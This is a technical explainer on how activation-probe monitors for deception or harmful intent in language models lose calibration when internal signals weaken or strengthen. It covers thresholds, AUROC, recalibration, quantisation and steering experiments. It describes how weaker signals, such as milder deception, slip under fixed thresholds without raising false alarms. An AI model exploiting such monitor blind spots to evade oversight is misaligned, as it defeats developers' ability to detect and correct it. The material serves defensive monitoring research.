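# Calibration of Activation-Based Monitors When Internal Signals Are Weaker or Stronger Than in Training

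## What activation-based monitors measure and what it means for them to be calibrated

An activation-based monitor is a small classifier that checks a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, for signs of a state such as deception, refusal or harmful intent. When the classifier's output passes a preset threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The developer can then block the answer, send it to a slower check that uses more compute, or log it for a person to read. Google runs monitors of this kind on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

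Developers choose a monitor's threshold using examples they already have. In use, the monitored state may produce a weaker or much stronger internal signal than it did in those examples. Calibration then concerns whether a given score still means the same thing, and the answer depends on how one defines "calibration" and "signal strength."

The question has become more pressing because the main alternative, having a second model read what the first one writes, is becoming somewhat less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while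 the limit for earlier models was problems that take about 6 minutes. Activation-based monitors can still be applied in such cases because a model computes activations whether or not it writes anything down.

### From activations to an alarm

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds, and wants an alarm when the assistant deceives a customer. The shop and its numbers are invented.

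The assistant processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it computes one vector of numbers per token, and that vector is the activation, written h. In Llama-3.3-70B, a widely studied open model, each activation has 8,192 entries and there are 80 layers. The shop picks a layer near the middle, collects a few thousand honest answers and as many deceptive ones, and trains a linear probe on the activations. The probe consists of a vector of weights w, as long as h, and a constant b. Its output is the score:

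s = w·h + b

The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation h by the matching weight in w and adds the results. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score is how far an activation lies along it. The shop averages over the tokens to get one score for a whole answer, though other rules exist and behave differently on long inputs.

The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

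p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 2 becomes 88% and a score of −2 becomes 12%. During training, an optimiser adjusts w and b to make these probabilities fit the labels, with the heaviest penalties for confident mistakes. Kramár and colleagues use the same sequence of score, logistic function and threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) follows the same sequence up to the threshold, using probes that are meant to detect conversations in which a lot could go wrong for someone.

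The shop's monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds 93%. Because the logistic function always rises with the score s, this is the same rule as raising an alarm when s exceeds 2.65, so the alarm would work just as well without converting the score to a probability.

### Error rates, and what AUROC leaves out

Suppose honest answers score −2 on average and deceptive ones +2, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Deception then raises the average score by 4 points, or two standard deviations.

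The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that set off the alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that do. At a threshold of 2.65, the shop's monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 37%. Lowering the threshold to 1.29 raises the rates to 5% and 64%. Each pair of rates is an operating point, and a monitor in use has only one at a time.

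Researchers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The shop's probe has a high AUROC, 0.92, even though it misses 63% of deceptive answers.

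Real probes show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of about 0.92 across six datasets, yet their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best language model they tested as a monitor caught 55%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluated detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training. For several families of attack, it found a high AUROC but a low detection rate at a threshold set for 5% false positives. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not measure whether a particular threshold was well placed. If a shift added 3 points to every score, honest and deceptive alike, the AUROC would not change, but the old threshold would no longer give the intended false-positive rate.

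### Calibrated probabilities

A probe has calibrated probabilities if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: among all the answers it puts at 70%, about 70% really are deceptive. To check this, one sorts answers into bins by stated probability and plots, for each bin, the share that turned out to be deceptive. The result is a reliability curve, also known as a calibration curve, and for a calibrated probe it runs along the diagonal. The expected calibration error boils the curve down to one number:

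ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |pₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, pₖ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and fₖ is the observed share of deceptive answers. An ECE of 0.05 means the predicted probabilities differ from the observed shares by 5 percentage points on average.

McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration curves for their three best kinds of probe. Most of the curves lay above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated the stakes relative to the language model that had supplied the labels. Calibration was particularly poor on two of the datasets. The researchers wanted to send the cases on which the probe was least certain to a monitor that uses more compute. Because the probabilities were not calibrated, they chose the cases nearest the median score rather than those near 50%.

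Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two standard ways to correct miscalibrated scores. Platt scaling uses held-out labelled examples to fit a slope and an offset to the scores, so that the logistic function of the adjusted score matches the observed frequencies. Isotonic regression doesn't assume a logistic shape and fits the non-decreasing step function that best maps scores to frequencies. Neither method can rank a deceptive answer above an honest one that originally scored higher, so they can make a probe's probabilities more accurate but can't fix poor ranking.

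### Calibrated thresholds

A threshold is calibrated when its false-positive rate in use matches the rate it was set to give. The usual method doesn't require the monitor's scores to be probabilities. An operator takes a calibration set of 1,000 honest answers held out of training, ranks them by score, and puts the threshold just below the tenth highest score, so that 1% of them exceed it. If 1% of honest answers in next month's traffic also exceed it, the threshold is calibrated. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for language-model agents, strictly separates the bound computed at calibration from the rate measured on test data because the two are used to answer different questions.

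Some developers set the threshold without a target false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted sum of false positives and misses on a validation set, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic. With no target rate to check against, the closest equivalent to calibration is that error rates in use match those in validation.

Setting a threshold for a target false-alarm rate uses only honest answers, so meeting the target doesn't show that a probe can detect deception. A probe that outputs random numbers would meet a 1% target while flagging only 1% of deceptive answers. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared several ways of transferring a probe from one language model to another, and set each threshold for 5% false alarms on half of a pool of 250 safe prompts. Any scoring function would produce a rate near 5% on the other half,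 because both halves come from the same pool. The share of unsafe prompts detected ranged from 6.2% for one transferred probe to 81.1% for another. When the calibration prompts came from a different source, the false-alarm rate also missed the target.

### One kind of calibration without the other

The shop's probe can have a calibrated threshold even when its probabilities are badly off. Half of its training answers were deceptive, and on a test set with the same balance its probabilities are exactly right. In real traffic, perhaps one answer in a thousand is deceptive. Honest answers still get the same scores, so the false-positive rate is still 1%. But an answer at the threshold, which the probe gives a 93% probability of being deceptive, now has about a 1.4% chance of being so, and the expected calibration error over all traffic is about 0.22. In 100,000 answers, the monitor would raise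 999 false alarms and catch 37 of the 100 deceptive answers. Platt scaling would fix the probabilities by subtracting about 6.9 from every score. This would keep the answers in the same order of suspicion, so the shop could continue to flag the same ones.

The problem also matters in practice, since balanced test sets are common. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, made each of their evaluation datasets half high-stakes and half low-stakes.

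The opposite failure can occur with a cruder probe that outputs only 10% or 90% and raises an alarm at 90%. In its second week, the assistant starts to handle disputed refunds, where more answers look suspicious and more of them are deceptive.

| | Stated probability 10% | Stated probability 90% (alarm) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 990 honest, 110 deceptive | 10 honest, 90 deceptive | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
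| Week 2 | 540 honest, 60 deceptive | 60 honest, 540 deceptive | 60 of 600, or 10% |

In both weeks, exactly 10% of the answers marked 10% and exactly 90% of those marked 90% are deceptive, so the expected calibration error is zero. The false-positive rate still rises tenfold in the second week, because a larger share of the honest answers is marked 90%. A team that checked only its reliability curve would miss this increase.

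### Three things "signal strength" can mean

The most direct measure of signal strength is how far the monitored state moves the projection w·h from its usual benign value, in benign standard deviations. By this measure, the shop's probe has a signal of strength 2. However, the projection depends on both how far the activation moves and in which direction. A half-hearted deception might move the activation only half as far along w. A different kind of deception might move it the full distance but at 60 degrees to w, which would also halve the rise in the score. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a weak version of the familiar state from a strong version of an unfamiliar one.

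Strength can also mean the length of the whole activation vector. A longer activation doesn't necessarily change the score, since the added length can be at right angles to w. But if every activation keeps its direction and grows by a quarter, w·h also grows by a quarter, for honest and deceptive answers alike. Suppose the shop's probe has b = −6, and w·h averages 4 on honest answers and 8 on deceptive ones. The average scores then go from −2 and +2 to −1 and +4. The gap between them widens from 4 points to 5, but honest answers also move closer to triggering the alarm. McKenzie and colleagues' probes are open to this by construction because they read activations before the layer norm, the step in which a model rescales each vector to a standard size, so differences in length directly affect their scores.

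Finally, a signal can be weak because few tokens carry it. If 20 tokens of a 200-token answer score +2 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.6, close to an honest answer's score, even though the deceptive sentence is as blatant as any in the training set. McKenzie and colleagues saw their probe's score drop when a request for help with harassing people followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. Kramár and colleagues designed one of their probes to keep a long input from diluting the signal from a short harmful passage.

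An experiment that varies one kind of signal strength may provide little evidence about the others. For example, scaling up whole activations changes the monitor's scores on honest examples, but making a lie milder does not.

### Why training examples tend to be clear-cut

The labels a probe needs are easiest to trust at the extremes. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, then rate each message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence in the rating. They discarded every message with a stakes rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence rating below 8. They had good reason to be strict, because when pairs of human annotators rated samples from the evaluation datasets, which had been through similar filtering, they agreed on high versus low only about 78% of the time. Labels for the discarded middle would presumably have been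 less reliable.

The scarcity of real examples has the same effect. Developers rarely find a deployed model deceiving someone of its own accord, so they tend to prompt models to deceive. The shop might instruct its assistant to lie outright about the refund policy, and then to answer the same questions truthfully. The resulting training set would contain plenty of flat falsehoods but no answer that is literally accurate and omits a three-week delay.

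The logistic curve still assigns a probability to that misleading answer. If the answer scores near 0, the probe gives it a probability of about 50%, which depends entirely on the shape of the curve between two groups of obvious cases. Standard test results would not reveal an error there if the test set went through the same filter. McKenzie and colleagues did filter theirs, so their AUROC and reliability curves also describe clear cases. Even so, their probes' AUROC fell from above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages to about 0.92 on the outside datasets. Those datasets differ from the training messages in length, vocabulary and subject, so the drop cannot be attributed specifically to weaker signals.

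## Theory: how weaker and stronger signals change scores, probabilities and error rates

A monitor's scores can change while its threshold stays fixed. Translation shifts every score by the same amount, rescaling multiplies every score by the same factor, and attenuation weakens the signal in harmful cases while leaving benign scores unchanged. All three can cause missed detections. The operator can restore the original performance by moving the threshold after translation or rescaling, but not after attenuation.

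### The starting point

Scores are easiest to work with when measured in benign standard deviations from the benign mean. Benign scores then follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Suppose harmful scores follow N(3,1), so the signal has a strength of 3. Only 1% of benign scores exceed 2.326, so an operator who wants a 1% false-positive rate sets the threshold there.

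Let m₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, m₁ and σ₁ those of the harmful scores, and t the threshold. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then:

False-positive rate = 1 − Φ((t − m₀) / σ₀)

True-positive rate = 1 − Φ((t − m₁) / σ₁)

AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²))

The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. Its formula holds because the difference between the two scores is normally distributed. With the numbers above, the monitor catches 75% of harmful cases and has an AUROC of 0.983.

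Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, state the same result in terms of activations. For a probe with a fixed direction w,

AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2), where SNR = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Here δ is the mean harmful activation minus the mean benign one, and Σ is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, so the denominator is the typical spread of scores within a class. In the example, this signal-to-noise ratio is 3. If every activation doubles in length, the numerator and denominator both double, so the AUROC stays the same.

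### When every score changes

Adding 1 to every score raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 9.2% and detection from 75% to 95%. Subtracting 1 lowers the false-positive rate to 0.04% and detection to 37%. The AUROC stays at 0.983 in both cases. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores restores both rates exactly.

If every score is halved, harmful scores average 1.5 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The old threshold is now 4.65 standard deviations above the benign mean, so fewer than two benign cases in a million set off the alarm. Detection falls to about 5%, but an operator who watched only the false alarms would think the monitor had improved. Halving the scores doesn't change their ranking, so a new threshold of 1.163 restores the 1% false alarm rate and the 75% detection rate.

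Multiplying every score by 1.5 has the opposite effect, so 6% of benign cases and 93% of harmful ones now exceed the threshold. The false-positive rate grows by a larger factor when the original target is stricter. The same scaling turns a 5% rate into 14%, and a 0.1% rate into 2%, twenty times the target. This is because a strict threshold sits far out in the tail, where a small change in spread makes a large relative difference to how many scores lie beyond it.

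In this example the benign mean is zero, so rescaling leaves it in place. Real activations grow or shrink about their own origin, which is rarely at the benign mean. Multiplying every activation by c both rescales and shifts the score, turning s = w·h + b into cs + (1 − c)b. The shop's probe had b = −6, so when its activations grew by 25%, each score s became 1.25s + 1.5.

The false-positive formula needs only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses the same two quantities to model how false alarms change when a developer updates the underlying model.

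### When only the harmful scores weaken

If the harmful mean falls from 3 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, detection drops to about 20% and the AUROC to 0.856. The benign scores are unchanged, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is still 2.326, and recalculating it for that rate would not restore detection. To catch 75% of harmful cases again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.826, where 20% of benign cases would also set off the alarm.

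The threshold is still perfectly calibrated, so a check that uses only benign examples cannot reveal this failure.

| Change | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC | True-positive rate after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores + 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores − 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores × 0.5 | under 0.001% | 5% | 0.983 | 75% |
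| All scores × 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Harmful mean × 0.5 | 1% | 20% | 0.856 | 20% |
| Harmful mean × 1.5 | 1% | 99% | 0.999 | 99% |

Attenuation lowers AUROC only slightly at first. If the signal weakens from 3.0 to 2.9 standard deviations, detection at the 1% threshold falls by about 3 percentage points and AUROC by only 0.003. AUROC changes little because most harmful scores are still far above most benign ones, so few pairs change order. Detection falls more because many harmful scores are so close to the threshold that a small loss takes them below it. Detection is most sensitive to signal strength when the average harmful score is at the threshold, which here means a signal strength of 2.326 and a detection rate of 50%.

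If the signal is stronger only in harmful cases, the alarm rate on benign cases stays at 1% and the detection rate approaches 100%. The probabilities become less accurate, however, as the calculation below shows.

### Varshney's simulation

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) tested translation and attenuation on constructed data, where the cause of each change was known. The paper is about quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs fewer resources to run. Developers may fit a probe on the full-precision model and then use it on the quantised one. Some quantisation methods add a constant offset to individual channels, so a translation of the scores is a realistic risk.

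The data were 1,200 artificial examples with 64 dimensions each. Before any change, the probe had an AUROC of 0.804 and an accuracy of 73.5% at its threshold. A large translation left the AUROC at 0.804 but cut accuracy to 55%, which is close to guessing. Refitting only the threshold raised accuracy to 71.9%. This recovered 91% of the loss by Varshney's measure, which compares the result with that of a probe retrained on the changed data.

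Varshney tested attenuation by shrinking the part of each activation that lay along the probe's direction. Shrinking it to 0.6 of its size cut accuracy to 67.5% and AUROC to 0.759, and refitting the threshold recovered 17% of the lost accuracy. Shrinking it to 0.3 cut accuracy to 57.9% and AUROC to 0.670, and refitting recovered 37%. Amplifying the same part by a factor of 1.5 raised AUROC to 0.825 and accuracy slightly, to 74.4%.

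Varshney's attenuation differs slightly from the one in the worked example because it shrinks both benign and harmful activations along one direction. The other parts of each activation also affect the score, and they keep their size. The shrunken direction carried 78% of the variance in the scores. If it had carried all of the variance, the attenuation would only have rescaled the scores, leaving the AUROC unchanged. In both versions, the AUROC falls because the signal shrinks relative to the noise.

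The simulation also suggests that the failures can be told apart by running the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model and regressing the new scores on the old. A translation gives a slope of 1 with a shifted intercept, while Varshney's two attenuations gave slopes of 0.69 and 0.45. A harmless rescaling could also give a slope below 1, but the points would then lie exactly on the line. In Varshney's data they scattered around it, with R² values of 0.95 and 0.72. Because the method needs scores for the same prompts before and after the change, it works for a quantised model but not for a milder kind of deception that the developer has never seen.

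Varshney notes that constructed changes show what a statistic can detect but not how often the failures occur. The study also measured accuracy, so its recovery percentages can't be converted directly into detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

### What happens to the probabilities

To see whether a probability is right, one needs the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the number that the logistic function turns into p. If benign and harmful cases are equally common, the odds that a case with score s is harmful equal the height of the harmful curve at s divided by the height of the benign one:

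e^(−(s − 3)²/2) / e^(−s²/2) = e^(3s − 4.5)

The correct log odds are therefore 3s − 4.5, a straight line, and a well-trained probe learns that line. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, give the general form for two normal distributions with equal variance σ²:

log odds = ((m₁ − m₀) / σ²) · (s − (m₀ + m₁) / 2)

If the signal's mean falls to 1.5, the correct line is 1.5s − 1.125, but the probe still computes 3s − 4.5. If the mean rises to 4.5, the correct line is 4.5s − 10.125.

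| Score | Probability from the probe | Correct if harmful mean is 1.5 | Correct if harmful mean is 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% | 0.004% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 75% | 3% |
| 2.25 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 3.75 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

With a weaker signal, the probe's probabilities are too low for every score below 2.25. In training, a score of 0 was good evidence that a case was benign, because harmful cases almost never scored that low. With the weaker signal, many do, and a quarter of the cases with that score are harmful. Above 2.25, the probe's probabilities are slightly too high.

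A stronger signal makes most of the intermediate probabilities too high, because harmful cases move to higher scores and leave mostly benign ones in the middle range. At a score of 2.25, the probe gives a probability of 90% when the correct value is 50%. A policy that blocks an answer whenever the probability reaches 90% would therefore block more benign answers than its designers expect from that number, even though the monitor has become better at telling harmful and benign cases apart.

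Platt scaling can repair the probabilities in all of these cases, given labelled examples from the new conditions. If L is the probe's log odds, the correct log odds are L − 3 after a translation of 1, 2L + 4.5 after all scores halve, and 0.5L + 1.125 after attenuation. Each correction needs only a slope and an offset, which Platt scaling fits. After attenuation, the corrected probabilities are accurate but less informative, and an average harmful case gets 75% instead of 99%. The labelled examples must include harmful cases at the new strength, while resetting a threshold needs only benign ones.

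Mixed signal strengths make calibration harder. Suppose half of the harmful cases have a signal of 3 and half have a signal of 1.5. The monitor catches 48% of them, and the AUROC is 0.919. The correct log odds are now a nonlinear function of the score, so Platt scaling can't fit them exactly. A more flexible method could, and would give a 14% probability of harm at a score of 0. That is correct for this mixture, but the correct probability would be 25% if later harmful cases all had a signal of 1.5, and 1% if they all had a signal of 3. A reliability curve that lies on the diagonal for a varied test set therefore doesn't show that the monitor is calibrated for any particular strength.

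### Scores far beyond the training range

A linear probe has no built-in limit on its confidence. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations at a chosen strength. If that direction is the probe's own, adding α units of it raises the probe's log odds by α times the length of its weight vector, wherever they started. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training probes for steering, uses this relationship to calculate exactly how much to add to reach any target probability.

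In the worked example, a score of 6 gives log odds of 13.5, or a probability of 99.9999%. Only about one harmful case in 700 scores that high, so the calibration data would contain few or no such cases to check that probability against. The probability comes from extending a line fitted to scores around 0 and 3.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed a similar problem in piecewise linear networks, a large family of more complex classifiers that includes many image classifiers. According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), the main cause is that standard training produces one set of weights and does not account for the uncertainty about them. Averaging over the plausible sets of weights makes the predictions less confident. For a linear probe, this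 happens because the scores from plausible probes differ more the further out an activation lies, and the differences grow as fast as the score itself.

The excess confidence rarely matters for a harmful input, which would be flagged anyway, but it does matter for a benign input that is unlike anything in the calibration set and happens to land far along the probe's direction. If such an input is given a 99.9999% probability of being harmful, it would never count as uncertain enough for a second check by a more compute-intensive monitor.

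The logistic function also compresses the top of the scale. In the example, the probability rises from 18% to 82% between scores of 1 and 2, but only from 98.9% to 99.9% between 3 and 4. Exact arithmetic would preserve the order of the cases, but rounding can create ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, any probability above about 99.8% rounds to 1. In the example, that would include every score above 3.6, or 28% of harmful cases, and those cases could no longer be ranked by probability. If the score itself is stored, the problem occurs only at much larger values.

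How fast the probabilities approach 0 and 1 depends partly on how strongly training penalises large weights. Gao and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can often separate labelled activations almost perfectly. Training without a penalty can then keep improving the fit by making the weights larger without limit. A penalty stops this, and Gao and colleagues choose its size by accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy depends only on whether each case falls above or below 50%, so this choice does not ensure sensible probabilities. If the example's weights and offset both doubled, accuracy would be the same, but a case that scored 2.25 would score 4.5, and its probability would rise from 90% to 98.9%.

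Recalibration methods also extrapolate. Platt scaling continues along its fitted curve. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the fixed shape of that curve pushes probabilities away from the centre and can lead to overconfidence. Isotonic regression has no data beyond the last step of its fitted curve. By default, the *IsotonicRegression* class in the calibration library pycalib extends that step, so every higher score gets the same probability, which is 100% if all the calibration examples on the step were harmful.

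In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, extending the last step is optional. By default, *IsotonicRegression* returns "not a number" for a score outside the calibration range, and checking whether that value exceeds a threshold always gives false. A monitor that raises an alarm when the probability exceeds 93% would therefore raise none for scores above that range, unless its programmers had handled the case separately. Isotonic regression also creates ties within the range, because all scores on one step get the same probability. For this reason, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* recommends the sigmoid method, Platt scaling, to users who need to keep the ranking intact.

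### What normalising can and cannot restore

Developers often normalise activations before passing them to a probe. Whether this helps when signal strength changes depends on the kind of normalisation and on which part of the signal has changed.

Dividing each activation by its own length removes any change that scales the whole vector equally. If every activation grows by a quarter, the normalised activations stay the same. Normalisation does little to correct for a weaker state when only the component along the probe's direction shrinks. For example, an activation of length 10 with a component of 3 along that direction has a normalised component of 0.30. If the state is half as strong, the component falls to 1.5 but the length falls only to 9.66, so the normalised component is 0.16 and nearly all of the loss remains.

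This kind of normalisation can also weaken a strong signal. Suppose something unrelated, such as an unusual text format, doubles the activation's length to 20 while the component along the probe's direction stays at 3. The normalised value is then 0.15, about the same as for the half-strength state.

Another common step is to standardise each entry of the activation by subtracting its training-set mean and dividing by its training-set standard deviation. Gao and colleagues show that folding these constants into the probe's weights and offset gives the same score from the raw activation. Standardising makes training easier, but it cannot adapt to new conditions because the constants never change.

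If the operator has new benign examples, recomputing the mean and standard deviation on their scores corrects for any translation or rescaling. Recomputing them has no effect after attenuation, because the benign scores still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Restandardising can cause false positives when operators have only unlabelled traffic. Suppose the original statistics came from a balanced test set, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, and live traffic is almost all benign. Rescaling and shifting the live scores to match the old statistics would push 32% of benign cases over the threshold, even though nothing had gone wrong with the probe. Shire and Kim likewise conclude that restandardising is valid only when the new reference data have the same class balance as the old.

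Restandardising can't restore a weakened signal, even when the proportion of harmful cases stays the same. If half of the cases are harmful both before and after the harmful mean falls to 1.5, matching the old statistics raises detection from 20% to 57%, but it also raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 9%. Lowering the threshold would have given the same two rates.

Shire and Kim cite a proof that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can give calibrated probabilities after every possible model update. This is plausible because a rise of 1 in every score in a week's traffic could mean that the model has changed or that the traffic has become slightly more harmful. The scores would be the same in both cases, but the correct probabilities would differ.

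### Where the assumptions matter

The worked example assumes normally distributed scores, equal variance in both groups and a fixed probe direction. Only the exact figures depend on the first two assumptions. For any score distributions, shifting or rescaling all the scores preserves their ranking. If attenuation leaves benign scores unchanged, a new threshold can't undo its effect without raising the false-positive rate.

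Ying and colleagues checked whether probe scores were normally distributed, using many probes on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness, was within 0.5 of a normal distribution's value in 73% of cases. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was within 1 of a normal distribution's value in 79%. Most of the notable exceptions came from a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

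These are good results for predicting an AUROC, which depends on the bulk of the scores, but they are less reassuring for a threshold that only 1% of benign cases should exceed. Suppose 2% of benign traffic comes from a group that scores N(2,1) instead of N(0,1), perhaps novelists writing about crime. The combined scores have a skewness of 0.13 and an excess kurtosis of 0.24, so they would look close to normal. But a threshold of 2.326 would give 1.7% false positives instead of 1%. Setting the threshold from actual benign scores avoids this error initially, but predictions of later changes can still be wrong if they use the normal formula.

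The assumption of equal variance matters most for the probabilities. If signal strength varies widely between harmful cases, harmful scores are more spread out than benign ones. If their standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, detection at the old threshold is 63% and the AUROC is 0.910. The correct log odds then form a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at a score of −1. A score of −4, to which the probe assigns almost no risk, would mean a 77% chance of harm. Such scores are very rare, and the exact figure depends heavily on the assumed tails. Still, a recalibration method whose output always rises with the score cannot reproduce a U-shaped curve.

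Kull and colleagues found a related problem in practice. Logistic calibration made the probabilities worse for several standard classifiers whose outputs were heavily skewed. This was partly because the researchers fed probabilities into the logistic curve, which cannot then leave perfectly calibrated inputs unchanged. If the input is a probe's log odds instead, the curve can leave it unchanged, with a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.

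A probe with a fixed direction cannot recover a weakened signal, but a retrained probe sometimes can, depending on why the signal weakened. Suppose the noise is equal in all directions and the mean score for harmful activations has fallen from 3 to 1.5. If harmful activations still move 3 units, but at 60 degrees to the old direction, a retrained probe could use the new direction and recover the full signal. If they move only 1.5 units in the old direction, no linear probe on that layer could do better than the old one.

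Ying and colleagues calculated how far apart the classes in each dataset would be along the best possible direction. The distance was always at least 22 standard deviations, which suggests that the old probes failed on new data because their direction was wrong, not because the information was missing. However, they estimated each distance on the same examples they used to find the direction. Some datasets had only a few hundred examples, while each activation in their largest model has 8,192 entries. With that few examples, some direction will nearly always separate those particular examples. Retraining also requires labelled examples of the weaker state, which are rare in filtered training sets.

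## Controlled experiments in which researchers set the strength of the signal

Researchers can produce weak and strong signals on demand. They do this by steering, which adds a direction v to the activation h that a model computed for an ordinary prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers set the strength of the signal with the coefficient α, repeat the process at a series of strengths, and record a detector's output at each one. They can also multiply the whole activation by a factor or add random noise to it. In every case they know the size of the change, whereas nobody knows the strength of the internal signal in a naturally occurring mild lie.

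As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have set the strength of an internal signal to test a monitor whose threshold was already fixed. Existing experiments vary the strength but measure other things, such as a probe's accuracy or a model's behaviour.

### Choosing a unit of strength

The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the size of a model's activations, which differs greatly between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports average activation lengths of 1,640 in Qwen3-1.7B, 326 in Gemma 2 2B and 39 in Llama 3.2 3B. A push of 300 units would be 18% of the average length in the first model, 92% in the second and nearly eight times the average in the third.

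*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more meaningful unit, the class gap. A coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without a behaviour exactly onto the average activation with it, and the study's coefficients run from −2 to +2. In the worked example from the theory section, one class gap was 3 benign standard deviations, and the half-strength signal would have a coefficient of 0.5.

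The layer at which the detector reads the activation also matters. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) recorded a logistic probe's score while steering a model's choices in economic games, and the score rose with the intended behaviour. If researchers add a probe's own direction and read the probe at the same layer, the score necessarily rises. Reading the probe at a later layer tests whether the effect lasts. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, added a probe's direction at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the effect disappeared a few layers later, but persisted when they added the direction at several consecutive layers. The coefficient therefore measures how much signal the researchers added, which can be far more than a probe at a later layer receives.

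### A model trained to notice injected signals

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) report the best-documented test of a detector across a range of signal strengths. They fine-tuned seven open models to report when someone had added a concept, such as "London", to their activations. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average activation for 152 everyday words from the activation for a prompt about the concept. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Training used 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16, and the tests used 121 other concepts.

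Their theory treats ordinary activations as normally distributed around a mean μ with covariance Σ. The best possible detector for a known vector v then computes

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

and the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little. The ratio is the signal strength, in benign standard deviations, for a detector that uses the ideal direction, and it is proportional to α. As α increases, the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate should therefore stay low at first, climb steeply and then level off.

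In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 0% at a signal strength (α) of 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa treat this as confirmation of the theory, but only the general shape fits well. With a 1% false-positive rate, 56% detection at α = 1 implies a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 2.48. The formula then predicts 14% detection at α = 0.5 and 99.6% at α = 2. No single SNR per unit of α gives both the observed 0% and the observed 94%.

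One likely reason for the shortfall at the top is that some concepts are harder to detect than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, all with the same coefficient. The model reported the injection in 38% of trials on average, but it never detected 63 of the concepts and detected 55 at least 90% of the time. It detected garlic and thunderstorms more easily than irony and pillows. An average detection rate at one strength therefore doesn't show whether a detector misses some states completely.

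Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested whether their detector responded to size alone. When they injected random noise of the same length as a concept vector, Gemma 2 9B correctly reported no concept injection 94% of the time. They also computed concept vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length. Vectors from logistic regression, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors, gave 91% detection. The rate was 64% at a similarity of 0.70 and 1% at 0.29. These rates are roughly what one would expect if the detector responded only to the part of each vector that lies along the training vector. At a strength of 2, a vector with a similarity of 0.29 would have an effective strength of about 0.6, close to the strength at which the sweep found no detection.

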